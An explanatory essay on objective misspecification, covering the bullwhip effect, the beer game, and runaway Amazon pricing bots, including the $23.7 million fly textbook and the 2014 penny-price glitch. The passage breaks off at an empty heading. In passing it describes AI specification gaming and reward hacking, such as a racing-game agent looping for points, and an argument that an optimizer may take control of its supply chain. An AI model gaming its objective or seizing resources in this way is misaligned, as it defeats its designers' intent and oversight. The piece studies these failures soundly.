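# Runaway ordering, pricing and trading systems, and what they show about objective misspecification

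## What objective misspecification is, and how automated systems run away

Objective misspecification occurs when the objective people give an automated system omits or misstates something they care about, so the system produces bad results by pursuing that objective well. For example, a secondhand bookseller with good reviews might expect buyers to pay a bit extra for a reliable shop, and set a program to price every book 20 percent above the nearest rival copy. If the rival charges $20, the program charges $24. This works for years, until the only other copy of some book belongs to a seller whose own program matches the highest price on the site. The rival's price rises to $24, then the bookseller's rises to $28.80, and the prices keep climbing. Both programs work exactly as their owners specified, but neither contains anything that would stop the climb.

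Companies use programs to order inventory, price goods and carry out much of the trading in shares, and some of those programs have quickly done expensive damage while following instructions. These episodes matter beyond commerce because AI research relies on a similar division of labor, in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest. Russell (2022) calls this the standard model in *If We Succeed*. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, sees very little chance of stating objectives completely and correctly once such machines leave the laboratory. Whether a runaway price supports his view depends on what caused it.

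An objective is what a system's owners set it to achieve or maximize, as they wrote it into a rule, code, a reward or instructions. The bookseller's program has the objective of pricing 20 percent above the rival. The bookseller wants income, but that is harder to write down, so the rival's price serves as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what buyers will pay. A constraint is a limit the system may not cross, even when crossing it would serve the objective, such as never listing a paperback above $60. The textbook section *Optimization* contrasts hard constraints with soft ones, which penalize an outcome and enter the objective as one term among others. Only hard constraints are constraints in the strict sense, because a big enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a soft one.

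A feedback signal is information that a system receives about the effects of its own actions and then acts on. The bookseller's program receives no sales figures, so it would keep listing a book at $400 even though nobody has bought it since it was listed at $30. The program does receive the rival's price, but this is worse than having no information, because the rival's price now follows the program's own.

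The program is also a fixed rule, a formula that maps inputs to actions without searching or learning. An optimizer searches among actions, or learns, to score higher on an objective. Given sales data and the objective "maximize income from this listing", an optimizer would try various prices and keep the ones that earned more. It might also find ways to score that nobody intended, which researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes a boat in a racing video game that learned to collect points by looping endlessly in a harbor, repeatedly catching fire, and never finished the race. A fixed rule can't do this because it doesn't search for ways to score.

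### Goodhart's law

Proxies often fail in a way known as Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This is the popular version of a remark by the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). In a standard example, described by a researcher in an account published by the University of Bonn (2023), the authorities paid a bounty for each rat tail. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, presumably left alive to breed, and some people set up rat farms.

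A proxy can diverge from its goal in at least four ways, according to a taxonomy by the researchers David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes. In the regressional form, the proxy differs from the goal, so selecting hard on the proxy partly selects for the difference. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, a basketball team that drafts on height alone gets tall players who aren't necessarily good at basketball. In the extremal form, the proxy tracks the goal over an ordinary range but not outside it. A rival's price of $20 is some evidence of what a paperback is worth, but a price of $2,000 suggests that something has gone wrong. In the causal form, the proxy and goal are correlated but the proxy doesn't cause the goal, so changing the proxy may not change the goal. In the adversarial form, an opponent exploits the proxy,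 such as a competitor who works out the 20 percent rule and posts decoy prices to raise the bookseller's.

How much damage follows depends partly on the mathematical relationship between the measure and the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, where pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong law, where it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, which is roughly how common very large errors are. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy. They model optimization by keeping only the cases where M exceeds a threshold m, and then raising m.

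Suppose G and ξ both follow bell curves, G varies more than ξ, and the two are uncorrelated. If the variance of G is twice that of ξ, the expected value of G among the surviving cases is about two-thirds of m, so the goal keeps rising with the measure. The correlation between M and G among those cases still falls to zero, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call this combination benign. In their other main example, ξ has a heavy tail, so enormous errors occasionally occur, and large errors tend to accompany low values of G. The expected value of G among the surviving cases then falls toward zero as m rises. Ranking used-car advertisements by apparent bargain is benign if the valuations are off by a few percent. If a few sellers have wound back the odometer, their cars fill the top of the list.

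So Goodhart's law is a tendency that depends on conditions. The researcher in the University of Bonn piece also says that pressure on a proxy need not make it useless, and gives competitive markets as one thing that limits the failure. Ordinarily, a shop that overprices a book loses the buyer to another shop, but the bookseller's trouble began with a title that only one other shop had.

### Russell's remark about omitted variables

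Goodhart's law concerns the quantity that an objective contains, while Russell made a claim about the quantities it leaves out. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* quotes a 2014 online discussion in which Russell considered a system that optimizes a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. Such a system, he wrote, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may dislike the solution very much. Because Russell wrote "often", evidence can support or undercut his claim.

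The reasoning rests on scarce resources. Neth gives an example with two good things, x and y, whose true value is x + y. Neither can go below zero, and resources limit the choices to those where 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The best available point has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An optimizer that maximizes x alone puts all the resources it can into x, which ends at about 4.25, while y falls to its lower extreme of zero.

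Whether anyone is worse off depends on where they started. From x = y = 3, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. From x = y = 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25, so the optimizer does a little good despite a badly incomplete objective. The total rises in the second case because y has a floor. If y could go far below zero, the optimizer would push it there for a small gain in x. The floor acts as a constraint, though nobody designed it as one. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general theorem about incomplete objectives in this kind of model, and Neth's floor is one reason to read the theorem's conditions closely.

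The post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* questions the remark itself, arguing that the pressure toward extremes is clear when a system maximizes something without limit but much less clear when it aims at an ordinary value, such as 15 widgets. It adds that such a target can still encourage extreme actions. If the system is penalized by the squared distance between its output and 15, its expected loss is the variance of output plus the squared distance between average output and 15. Normal production can bring the average to 15, but the system also has a reason to build excess capacity and take control of its supply chain to reduce the variance.

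*AGI is likely to be cautious* raises a different objection, that an optimizer will drive omitted variables to extremes only if it knows its environment perfectly, which no real system does. This has some force for a system that takes its own ignorance into account, but little for a trading program that treats its inputs as true, because ignorance doesn't make that program more cautious.

The remark concerns optimizers, but many of the programs that have run away followed fixed rules. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) counts most published examples of reward hacking as benign and derives conditions under which simple or random behavior is safe and catastrophe comes from extraordinary competence. Catastrophe in the paper's sense is far worse than an absurd price. Still, a pricing formula is very simple, so if one does serious damage, the cause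 is unlikely to be its skill at pursuing an objective.

### Loop gain

What carries a fixed rule to an extreme is usually a feedback loop. The bookseller's program takes the rival's price as its input, and the rival's program takes the bookseller's. A disturbance that travels round such a loop comes back multiplied by some factor, the loop gain. If the gain is above 1 the disturbance grows on every trip, and if it is below 1 it dies out. For a disturbance of 100 units:

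| Rounds completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 0.8 | 100 | 80 | 64 | 33 | 11 |
| Gain of 1.2 | 100 | 120 | 144 | 249 | 619 |

The bookseller's rule multiplies the price by 1.2 and the rival's matching rule multiplies it by 1, so the gain is 1.2 and a $20 book costs about $124 after ten rounds. If the rival's program had undercut by a third instead, the gain would have been 1.2 × 2/3, or 0.8, and the price would have fallen to about $2 over the same ten rounds. A loop with a gain below 1 settles down, but it can settle at a level its owners don't want. The bookseller's code is the same in both cases, but the gain depends on both programs, so an owner who tests only one will not find it. Rudner and Toner consider faults that stay hidden in testing the more worrying kind for anyone deciding where to use machine learning, and the same is true of much simpler software.

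A feedback loop's gain is the factor by which a disturbance grows each round. At a gain of 1.2, ten rounds multiply a disturbance by about six whether they take ten days or ten seconds, but shorter rounds leave people less time to notice. In practice, the gain also changes. It falls when buyers stop buying or money runs out, and it rises when more programs start reacting to the same number.

Loops run fastest in financial markets. An order there is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity, either at the best available price or only at a named price or better, whereas in a supply chain it is a request to a supplier. Liquidity is how much people can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. A good deal of it comes from market makers, firms that offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earn the difference. Many of them can pull back when the risk looks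 too great. An investor with a very large order often uses an execution algorithm, a program that splits the order into small ones and decides when to send them. When liquidity is thin, each small order moves the price further. If the algorithm is selling and other programs react to the falling price by selling too, the loop gain rises just as market makers are pulling back.

### Five causes and four questions

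At least five different faults could lead to a paperback being priced at $4,000. They need different repairs, and you can't tell from the price alone which fault occurred.

| Cause | How it could happen in the bookshop | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong objective | The program maximizes the listed price, while the owner wants income | Restate the objective |
| A missing constraint | The program has a sensible aim but no price ceiling | Add the ceiling |
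| A missing or misleading feedback signal | The program never learns that the book has stopped selling | Supply sales figures |
| A software or input error | The program reads $33.33 as $3,333 and adds 20 percent | Correct the code, check the inputs |
| An interaction of systems that each work as intended | Two shops' programs price off each other | Break or damp the loop |

Rudner and Toner distinguish between the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (what the designer wrote down) and the revealed specification (what the system does). Misspecification is a gap between the ideal and design specifications. A software error creates a gap between the design and revealed specifications, and doesn't show whether the design specification was good. They add that a system with a well-specified objective can still do harm.

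The boundaries between causes blur, and several causes can be present at once, as they are in the bookshop. The bookseller surely didn't want $4,000 paperbacks, so the missing price ceiling and the missing sales figures could both be called flaws in the objective. But if the objective is taken to include everything the owner would have wanted, every accident becomes a case of misspecification and the term explains nothing. It is more useful to ask what smallest change would have prevented the accident.

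For a policymaker considering a new system, Rudner and Toner suggest asking what objective it has and what perverse behavior could follow from optimizing it. After an accident there is more to go on, and four questions do most of the sorting:

1. What did its owners tell the system to do?
2. Did it do that?
3. What was missing?
4. Would a better objective have prevented the harm?

The last question is the hardest to answer, because in hindsight we can always find an objective that would have forbidden whatever happened. A fair answer considers only objectives that the owners could have written with what they knew at the time. The bookshop's owner told the program to price 20 percent above the rival, and it did, with no price ceiling and no sales data. A better objective, such as maximizing income with sales figures to learn from, would probably have stopped the climb once buyers disappeared.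 A $60 ceiling would have stopped it sooner and with much less work, so the bookshop is a fair example of a missing constraint but a rather weak one of a wrong objective.

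## The bullwhip effect: how ordering rules amplify small changes in demand

The bullwhip effect is the tendency of orders to vary more at each step up the supply chain from the customer. A shop that sells about 100 packs of diapers a week might order 90 one week and 115 the next. Its wholesaler might then order 70 and 150, and the factory might run overtime one month and stand half idle the month after. Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, credit the name to executives at Procter & Gamble. The executives noticed that consumer demand for Pampers was fairly steady, but retailers' orders fluctuated, and wholesalers' orders to the company fluctuated even more.

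A supply chain passes a disturbance along a line of businesses, each of which multiplies it, so the growth stops where the line ends, unlike in the bookshop's loop. The results are rarely as extreme as a $4,000 paperback, but this amplification is much more common, and people were causing it long before computers placed orders. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) cites accounts of it going back to 1923. The best known early treatment is Jay Forrester's 1961 book *Industrial Dynamics*, which illustrated the effect with a series of cases. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) summarizes Forrester's view that a company's structure and ordinary policies can themselves cause the swings.

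### The beer game

Teachers at MIT developed the beer distribution game to show management students how this happens. Four players make up a supply chain. The retailer sells to customers and orders from the wholesaler, who orders from the distributor, who orders from the factory, which brews the beer. Each week, every player decides only how much to order or, at the factory, how much to brew. Orders and shipments both take time, so beer arrives several weeks after a player orders it, or later if the supplier has run out.

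Each week, a player pays $0.50 for every case in stock and $1 for every case they owe but can't deliver. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players may not talk to one another. Each player starts with 12 cases. Customers buy four cases a week at first, then a steady eight a week from week 5 until the game stops at about week 36.

For a study published in its final form in 1989, Sterman collected results from 48 games over four years and kept the 11 with reliable bookkeeping. These had 44 players, including students and senior executives. Each team's objective was to minimize the cost of the whole chain, and every player put a dollar into a pot that went to the team with the lowest cost. The table gives averages for the 11 games.

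| | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak order (cases a week) | 8 | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Variance of orders | 1.6 | 13 | 23 | 45 | 72 |
| Cost over the game | – | $383 | $635 | $630 | $380 |
| Benchmark cost | – | $46 | $50 | $54 | $54 |

Customers began buying four more cases a week, and at its peak the factory was brewing 28 more a week than at the start. The average team spent $2,028, about ten times the benchmark of $204. That benchmark is the lowest cost Sterman found by simulating a simple ordering rule with many different settings. The game is too complicated for anyone to calculate the optimum, so a perfect player might spend even less. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the players, because Sterman could choose settings that suited this pattern of demand, which they had no way of knowing.

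The same ordering rule also describes what the players did wrong:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock in hand − β × stock on order)

Here α is the share of any shortfall that a player tries to correct each week, and β is the share of the beer already on order that they take into account. Costs are lowest when both equal 1. When Sterman fitted the rule to the players' actual orders, it explained 71 percent of the variation on average. The average β was 0.34, so the players acted as if about two-thirds of the beer on its way to them didn't exist. Sterman compares this to a diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes because they are still hungry and the first meal hasn't come.

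Two of the factories show how much β matters. The factory player on the Grizzly team had a β of zero, so they ignored beer already on order. For three weeks in a row, they ordered about two-thirds of the same shortfall because none of the new beer had arrived yet. The factory's orders peaked at 50 cases a week, and its stock later reached 69 cases, when the distributor was ordering about five a week. On the Suds team, the distributor's orders also peaked at 50, but the factory player counted everything on order and corrected only 35 percent of a shortfall each week. The factory's orders swung less than the distributor's, so a single careful player can damp the disturbance.

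Most players blamed the customers. When the organizers asked them afterward to sketch customer demand, they typically drew a steep rise followed by a collapse, and some flatly disbelieved the real figures. Many thought that better forecasts of customer demand would have saved them. As Sterman points out, even a perfect forecast won't stop a manager from ordering too much if the manager ignores what is already on order. (Language models can amplify orders in the same game, as Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, found.)

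### Four ways to amplify demand without making a mistake

Sterman's players made an error, but Lee and colleagues showed that the effect also occurs without one, so better managers or a well-written program wouldn't get rid of it. Their model starts with a retailer whose orders vary exactly as much as its sales, which is possible under four conditions: the retailer doesn't forecast from past sales, the supplier never runs out, placing an order has no fixed cost, and the price never changes. They then drop the conditions one at a time. In each case, the retailer still correctly minimizes its own cost, but its orders become more variable than its sales.

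Lee and colleagues call forecasting from recent sales **demand signal processing**. Suppose that half of any change from normal demand tends to carry over into the next week. If sales rise from the usual 100 cases to 110, the retailer should replace the 110 it sold and also stock up for the higher sales it now expects. With immediate delivery, their formula gives a best order of 115. If delivery takes four weeks, the retailer has more weeks of higher sales to cover, and the best order is about 120. The variance of its orders is 1.75 times the variance of its sales with immediate delivery, and about 2.9 times with four-week delivery. The wholesaler then treats these orders as its own demand and forecasts from them in the same way.

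**Order batching** happens because paperwork and half-empty trucks make small orders expensive. Suppose 20 retailers each sell about 10 cases a day, with a standard deviation of 3, and order once every five working days. If four of them order each day, the orders the supplier receives each day have a variance of 180, the same as the retailers' combined daily sales. If each retailer picks its day at random, the variance is 8,180. If they all order on Mondays, it is 160,180. Lee and colleagues consider this bunching common and mention manufacturers that receive more than 70 percent of a month's orders in its last week.

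**Price promotions** give a retailer reason to buy ahead. In one of their examples, the retailer restocks to 100 units when the price is low but only to 30 when it is high. After a discount, it orders nothing for three periods, even though its customers keep buying. The manufacturer's own discount causes this swing in orders.

**Rationing** has the most dramatic effect. When a supplier runs short, it often divides its stock in proportion to each buyer's order. A retailer that needs 100 units and expects to receive half of its order has a reason to order 200, as do its competitors. The supplier uses orders as a proxy for need and the buyers exploit it, which is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. When the shortage ends, buyers who can cancel or return goods no longer want the extra units, and the supplier may already have expanded to make them.

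This doesn't settle what went wrong in the beer game. Lee and colleagues accept that players neglect stock on order, but suggest that they may also be reacting reasonably to a demand pattern they don't know. Croson and Donohue (2003), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, ran a version that removed the rational causes and told every player how demand was distributed, and the effect persisted. The cost-minimizing retailer in Lee and colleagues' model also counts everything it has on order, which players with a β of 0.34 clearly did not. So people make expensive mistakes, but correcting them would leave the four other causes in place.

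### How much a simple forecast amplifies

One of the simplest ways to forecast demand is to average recent sales. *Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a simple supply chain* (Chen, Drezner and colleagues, 2000) calculates how much variability this adds to orders. Let L be the lead time, in weeks, between ordering goods and receiving them, and let p be the number of past weeks in the average. Each week, the ordering program sets a target for stock, including stock on order, equal to L times average weekly sales. It then orders enough to replace last week's sales, plus or minus any change in the target.

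The target changes because a new week enters the average and an old one drops out. Each week has a weight of 1/p in the average, and the program multiplies the average by L, so the target moves by L/p times the difference between the two weeks. This gives

order = (1 + L/p) × last week's sales − (L/p) × sales p weeks before that.

If sales in different weeks are independent, the variance of orders divided by the variance of demand is (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)², which multiplies out to

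1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

This is a lower bound, because a program that also adjusts its safety stock to recent forecast errors will vary its orders at least this much.

With a lead time of four weeks and a five-week average, the ratio is 3.88. If customers buy 10 extra cases in a single week, the program orders 18 extra the following week and 8 fewer five weeks after that. With a ten-week average, the ratio falls to 2.12, and the program responds to the same 10 cases by ordering 14 extra and later 4 fewer. A longer average makes orders vary less, but it also makes them respond more slowly to a real change in demand.

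If only the retailer knows what customers are buying, every other business has to forecast from the orders it receives, and the ratios multiply along the chain. If the retailer shares its sales figures, every business can use the same forecast, and L in the formula becomes the total of the lead times up to its stage. The next table gives order variance as a multiple of the variance of customer demand, with a lead time of four weeks at each stage.

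| | 5-week average, not shared | 5-week average, shared | 10-week average, not shared | 10-week average, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 3.9 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Wholesaler | 15.1 | 9.3 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Distributor | 58.4 | 17.3 | 9.5 | 6.3 |
| Factory | 226.6 | 27.9 | 20.2 | 9.3 |

Sharing sales data lowers the factory's figure by almost nine-tenths with the shorter average and by about half with the longer one. Some of the effect remains because each business still has to cover its lead time using a forecast that keeps changing.

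The biggest numbers in the table are unrealistic because the model lets a business place negative orders, which means returning goods at no cost. A factory receiving orders with 227 times the variance of sales would usually be handling enormous returns. Chen and colleagues report that allowing free returns made little difference in their simulations, but it must matter at that extreme. The formula also describes a retailer that, in a sense, reacts too much to changes in sales. If sales vary at random around a fixed average, the retailer would do best to keep one target, and its orders would then match its sales. It keeps updating the target because it can't be sure that the average is fixed.

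### Cisco, Nike and the overstocks of 2022

Cisco, which makes equipment for routing internet traffic, sold more than it expected to through most of 2000. In May it warned that shortages of parts could hold it back, according to Associated Press' *Cisco Tops Expectations for 9th Straight Quarter* (2000). By April 2001 it had so much excess inventory that it expected to take a charge of about $2.5 billion. eWEEK's *Cisco Limping From Sudden Shortfall* (2001) put the fall in revenue from the previous quarter at 30 percent. The charge came to $2.25 billion, in a quarter for which Cisco reported sales of $4.73 billion, and the company later reduced it by $187 million. In August 2001 Cisco reported a net loss of $1.01 billion for the year, even though sales had grown by 18 percent.

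The rationing game would produce a shortage, then heavy buying, then a glut, and Cisco could have been caught in it both as a buyer of scarce parts and as a supplier to anxious customers. But the boom in internet equipment also ended that winter. Even a company that had ordered the right amount for continued growth would have been left with unsold routers, and the size of the charge doesn't show how much each cause contributed. Automation probably played a small part, because Cisco's write-downs that year covered commitments to buy as well as goods in hand, and managers normally approve commitments on that scale.

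Software played a larger part at Nike than in the other two cases. In February 2001 the company told investors that problems with its new planning system, supplied by i2 Technologies, had left it with too many of some shoes and too few of others. It estimated the lost sales at up to $100 million for the quarter. i2 disputed how much of this was its fault. Nike is also the weakest of the three examples of a bullwhip, because a bullwhip distorts the timing and total volume of orders, whereas Nike ordered the wrong mix, which suggests a software or input error.

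The overstocks of 2022 look more like the beer game. During the pandemic Americans bought unusually large amounts of furniture, televisions and garden equipment while ships queued outside the ports, so retailers ordered more and earlier. Then shoppers went back to spending on travel and other services, but the late goods still arrived. At the end of April 2022 Target held 43 percent more inventory by value than a year before, and Walmart about a third more. Target cut prices and canceled orders, and its profit for the following quarter fell by about 90 percent. In the formula above, longer lead times alone make orders more variable. Large retailers use software for much of their routine ordering, and a forecast based on pandemic sales could have prolonged the mistake, but late ships and a sudden change in shopping habits would also have misled people ordering by hand.

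### Industries that smooth demand

If most firms amplified changes in demand as strongly as the formula suggests, national statistics would show much larger swings in manufacturing than in retail. *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) looked for this pattern in data on US industries. It found that wholesalers amplified changes in demand but most retail and manufacturing industries did not, and that manufacturers' demand was not substantially more volatile than retailers'.

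Seasonality explains a good part of this, because the bullwhip effect is mainly a response to unexpected changes in demand. A toymaker knows that December is coming and can build up stock from summer, so its production varies less than its sales. Cachon and colleagues found that highly seasonal industries tend to smooth demand and that others tend to amplify it. Of their 75 industries, 39 amplified demand in the raw figures, and 61 did so when the seasonal pattern was removed.

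*Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray and Mendelson, 2012) used data on 4,689 public US companies from 1974 to 2008. Company data can reveal amplification that industry totals hide, since one firm's large order may coincide with another's small one. On average, the variance of a company's orders exceeded that of its demand by 15.8 percent, but companies differed enormously, and about 35 percent showed no amplification. The 15.8 percent is far below the 288 percent that the formula gives for a five-week average. Part of the gap is probably due to the data, because quarterly accounts hide variation within the quarter, such as when a supplier gets all its orders on Mondays. Later work, such as *In search of intra-industry bullwhips* (Jin, DeHoratius and Schmidt, 2017), examines whether the effect arises in shipping, manufacturing or ordering.

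Bray and Mendelson found that the average bullwhip effect was a third smaller in 1995–2008 than in the two decades before. Electronic ordering and shared sales data spread during those later years. This doesn't prove that the technology helped, but it makes it hard to argue that computers made things worse overall. Bray and Mendelson also show that amplifying changes in demand can be a firm's best policy when holding the wrong amount of stock costs it a lot and changing the rate of production costs it little, so variable orders aren't always a sign that something is broken.

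### What the ordering rules lacked

A retailer sets an ordering rule to keep down its own storage and shortage costs, and in Lee and colleagues' models the rule keeps them as low as any rule could. The moving-average program follows a fixed rule and the cost-minimizing retailer is an optimizer, yet both amplify changes in demand, so pursuing the objective more skillfully doesn't solve the problem.

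Businesses further up the supply chain saw only the orders they received, not what end customers were buying. Those orders mixed real changes in sales with the effects of other firms' forecasting, ordering in batches, and asking for more than they needed.

Players of the beer game gave too little weight to stock they had ordered but not yet received, which was the feedback that mattered most to them. Each player kept a written record of their orders but mostly failed to act on it. This is the easiest fault to fix with automation, because a program can add up every open order.

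Real supply chains also have no one responsible for the cost of the whole chain. Each firm's objective leaves out the costs it imposes on its suppliers, which is the best argument for calling the bullwhip effect a case of objective misspecification. But a retailer's owners mostly don't care about the factory's overtime bill, so the retailer's ordering rule doesn't misstate what they want. The beer game is also evidence against the argument, because its players were trying to minimize the whole chain's cost, with money at stake, and still spent ten times as much as necessary. A shared objective would help most with rationing and promotions, where one firm gains at another's expense. Under rationing, for example, a retailer may order 200 units to get 100, which a single owner of the whole chain would have no reason to do.

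The bullwhip effect is therefore good evidence that systems can do harm together while each works as intended, but rather poor evidence of a wrong objective. The remedies companies have tried fit this reading, since most leave each firm's objective unchanged. Procter & Gamble took over restocking diapers at Walmart, so that one company did the forecasting for both. General Motors allocates scarce cars by dealers' past sales, which a dealer can't inflate by placing a bigger order. Lee and colleagues also describe a common contract in which a buyer submits a forecast 18 weeks before delivery. The buyer may change it by up to 30 percent four weeks later and by up to 15 percent four weeks after that, and the result becomes a binding order. Because the contract limits how much a buyer can change an order out of panic, the supplier no longer has to guess how much of the order is due to it.

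## The $23.7 million textbook: two pricing bots in a loop

The imaginary bookseller who prices 20 percent above a rival has a real counterpart. In April 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology lab at Berkeley went to buy a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's 1992 book on how fruit flies develop, on Amazon. Eisen (2011) reports in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that the book was out of print and that Amazon listed 15 used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91 plus $3.99 shipping.

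Eisen first suspected a joke by a graduate student with too much time, but both sellers had thousands of customer ratings. The next day both copies cost nearly $2.8 million, and by the evening the more expensive one was at $3,536,675.57. When he compared the prices, he found the same ratios repeating. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. This went on until April 18, when the price peaked at $23,698,655.93.

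### The arithmetic of the climb

The loop gain was 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684. Each daily round therefore raised both prices by about 27 percent, and they doubled in just under three days. A news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of accounts of automated system failures, gives bordeebook's price on the first day as $2,198,177.95. Ten rounds multiply that price by 10.78, which comes within $100 of the peak. CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011) dates Eisen's observations to April 8 through April 18, which also fits ten rounds. The two constants explain the whole climb he saw, so nobody was adjusting the prices by hand during that time, and neither program was responding to buyers.

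Nobody recorded how the climb began. If the price had started at about $100 and followed the same rules throughout, it would have taken 52 rounds to reach the peak, which would put the start in late February. Two fairly large booksellers would then have missed the climb for more than seven weeks.

An undercut of more than about 21 percent would have made the price fall instead, just as a large enough undercut would in the imaginary bookshop. The table shows how the price of a $100 book changes under three pairs of rules.

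| Rules | Gain per round | After 10 rounds | After 30 rounds | After 52 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% markup, 0.17% undercut (the real pair) | 1.268 | $1,078 | $125,310 | $23.4 million |
| 27% markup, 25% undercut | 0.953 | $62 | $24 | $8 |
| Both undercut by 0.17% | 0.997 | $97 | $90 | $84 |

The last pair, two sellers who each undercut the other by 0.17 percent, looks harmless only because a round took a day. *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (Chen, Mislove and Wilson, 2016) reports that Amazon's documentation allowed sellers to change a price every 20 minutes. At that pace, those two sellers would halve a price in about three days, and the real sellers' price would have risen from $100 to $23 million in under 18 hours.

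Downward loops are probably more common than upward ones. In *The Genetics of Book Price Design* (2011), Dan Gregory, a rare-book dealer who prices by hand, writes that most automated book prices fall, often to a penny, where high-volume sellers make their money from the shipping charge. He regards the million-dollar listing as the odd exception. Downward loops were still familiar in August 2026, when the software company Repricer published a guide for customers called *Why Your Amazon Repricing Keeps Lowering Your Price to the Bottom*. It says that a tool in this state is working correctly, and that two such tools will take turns undercutting each other by a penny until both reach their minimum. Downward loops end on their own because a price has to stay above zero, but someone has to stop an upward loop.

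### What the sellers may have wanted

Neither seller answered CNN's questions, so their motives are guesswork. Eisen found profnath's pricing easy to explain, since it presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Bordeebook's higher price is harder to explain, because buyers could see the cheaper copy on the same page. Perhaps it relied on its much longer record of good ratings, but Eisen preferred another explanation, that bordeebook didn't have the book. If someone ordered it, bordeebook would buy profnath's copy and forward it, and its 27 percent higher price would cover the cost and leave a profit.

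Some sellers do list books they don't hold and order them from someone else once a customer has paid. IOBA, an association of online booksellers, calls them bookjackers. Gregory's rival explanation is that some sellers price above everyone else to suggest that their copy is better or that they know something about it.

How we judge the rule depends on which guess is right. If bordeebook was selling on its reputation, the rival's price was a proxy for what buyers would pay, and by April that proxy had become useless. If bordeebook didn't have the book, the rival's price was bordeebook's cost. A sale at the peak would have meant buying profnath's copy for about $18.65 million and keeping about $5 million before fees. On that reading, the formula did what a sensible owner would want at any price, and the only problem was that no customer would ever pay that much.

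On April 19 profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, which is 1.27059 times as much. Accounts differ on who stepped in. Eisen wrote only that somebody noticed, *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) credits profnath, and UPI (2011) reported that it was probably an Amazon worker. Bordeebook's program evidently kept running, because it marked up the corrected price by the same ratio as before.

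The price then rose again, to $237.19 by April 23 and $976.98 by April 25, and Eisen suspected a second spiral. It can't have been quite the same as the first, because a fourfold rise in two days is much faster than the old rules allow at one round a day. Also, by April 26 AskWoody, a computing newsletter, could find only one new copy on sale, from bordeebook.

### The penny sales of December 2014

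The best-known case of repricing software setting prices too low had a different cause. RepricerExpress, a company in Derry, Northern Ireland, sold software that adjusted Amazon sellers' prices to keep them competitive. Between 7 and 8 p.m. on Friday, December 12, 2014, the software sent prices as low as 1p to Amazon's British site for its customers' goods, including mattresses, headphones and phones. Business Insider's *Amazon's Penny Pricing Glitch Nearly Ruined This Company* put the number of affected sellers at more than 2,000.

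One of them, the toy seller Martin Le Corre, found out when a competitor phoned him. By the end of the hour he had 1,600 orders, he told The Guardian (*Amazon sellers hit by nightmare before Christmas*). A customer in Kent bought 59 mobile phones from another seller at a penny each. The video game retailer Go2Games shipped goods worth £10,990.78 for which customers had paid £146.59, according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014).

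Amazon canceled most of the orders, but its warehouses had already sent some of the goods, so the losses fell mainly on sellers who kept their stock there. One seller phoned Amazon to stop a penny order, but saw it marked as dispatched 24 hours later. Amazon told sellers to seek compensation from the software company. Five days after the failure, Derry Daily (2014) reported that, according to sellers, the company hadn't offered any.

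The penny prices came from a software fault, not a price war. A price war could also end at a penny, but undercutting works product by product and depends on who else is selling, and here the prices of unrelated goods from unrelated sellers collapsed within the same hour. RepricerExpress also emailed its customers that the problem lay in its own software, and it spent the evening restoring the prices they had originally entered. By that Sunday it still hadn't said what was wrong with the code. The sellers had asked for competitive prices and the software did something else, so the episode isn't evidence for or against competitive prices as an objective.

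Amazon already had a constraint on prices, a check that took down listings with suspicious prices. But sellers could switch off its low-price and high-price halves separately, as EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Feature Helps Avoid Costly Pricing Errors* had explained in January 2014. A week before the failure, Amazon told British sellers that it would end the blanket opt-out on January 14, 2015, and that they would then have to set a minimum and maximum price for each product or accept Amazon's default checks. EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch* adds that a fault at another repricing service had reportedly produced penny listings for about 100 merchants in 2012.

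### When the inputs are wrong

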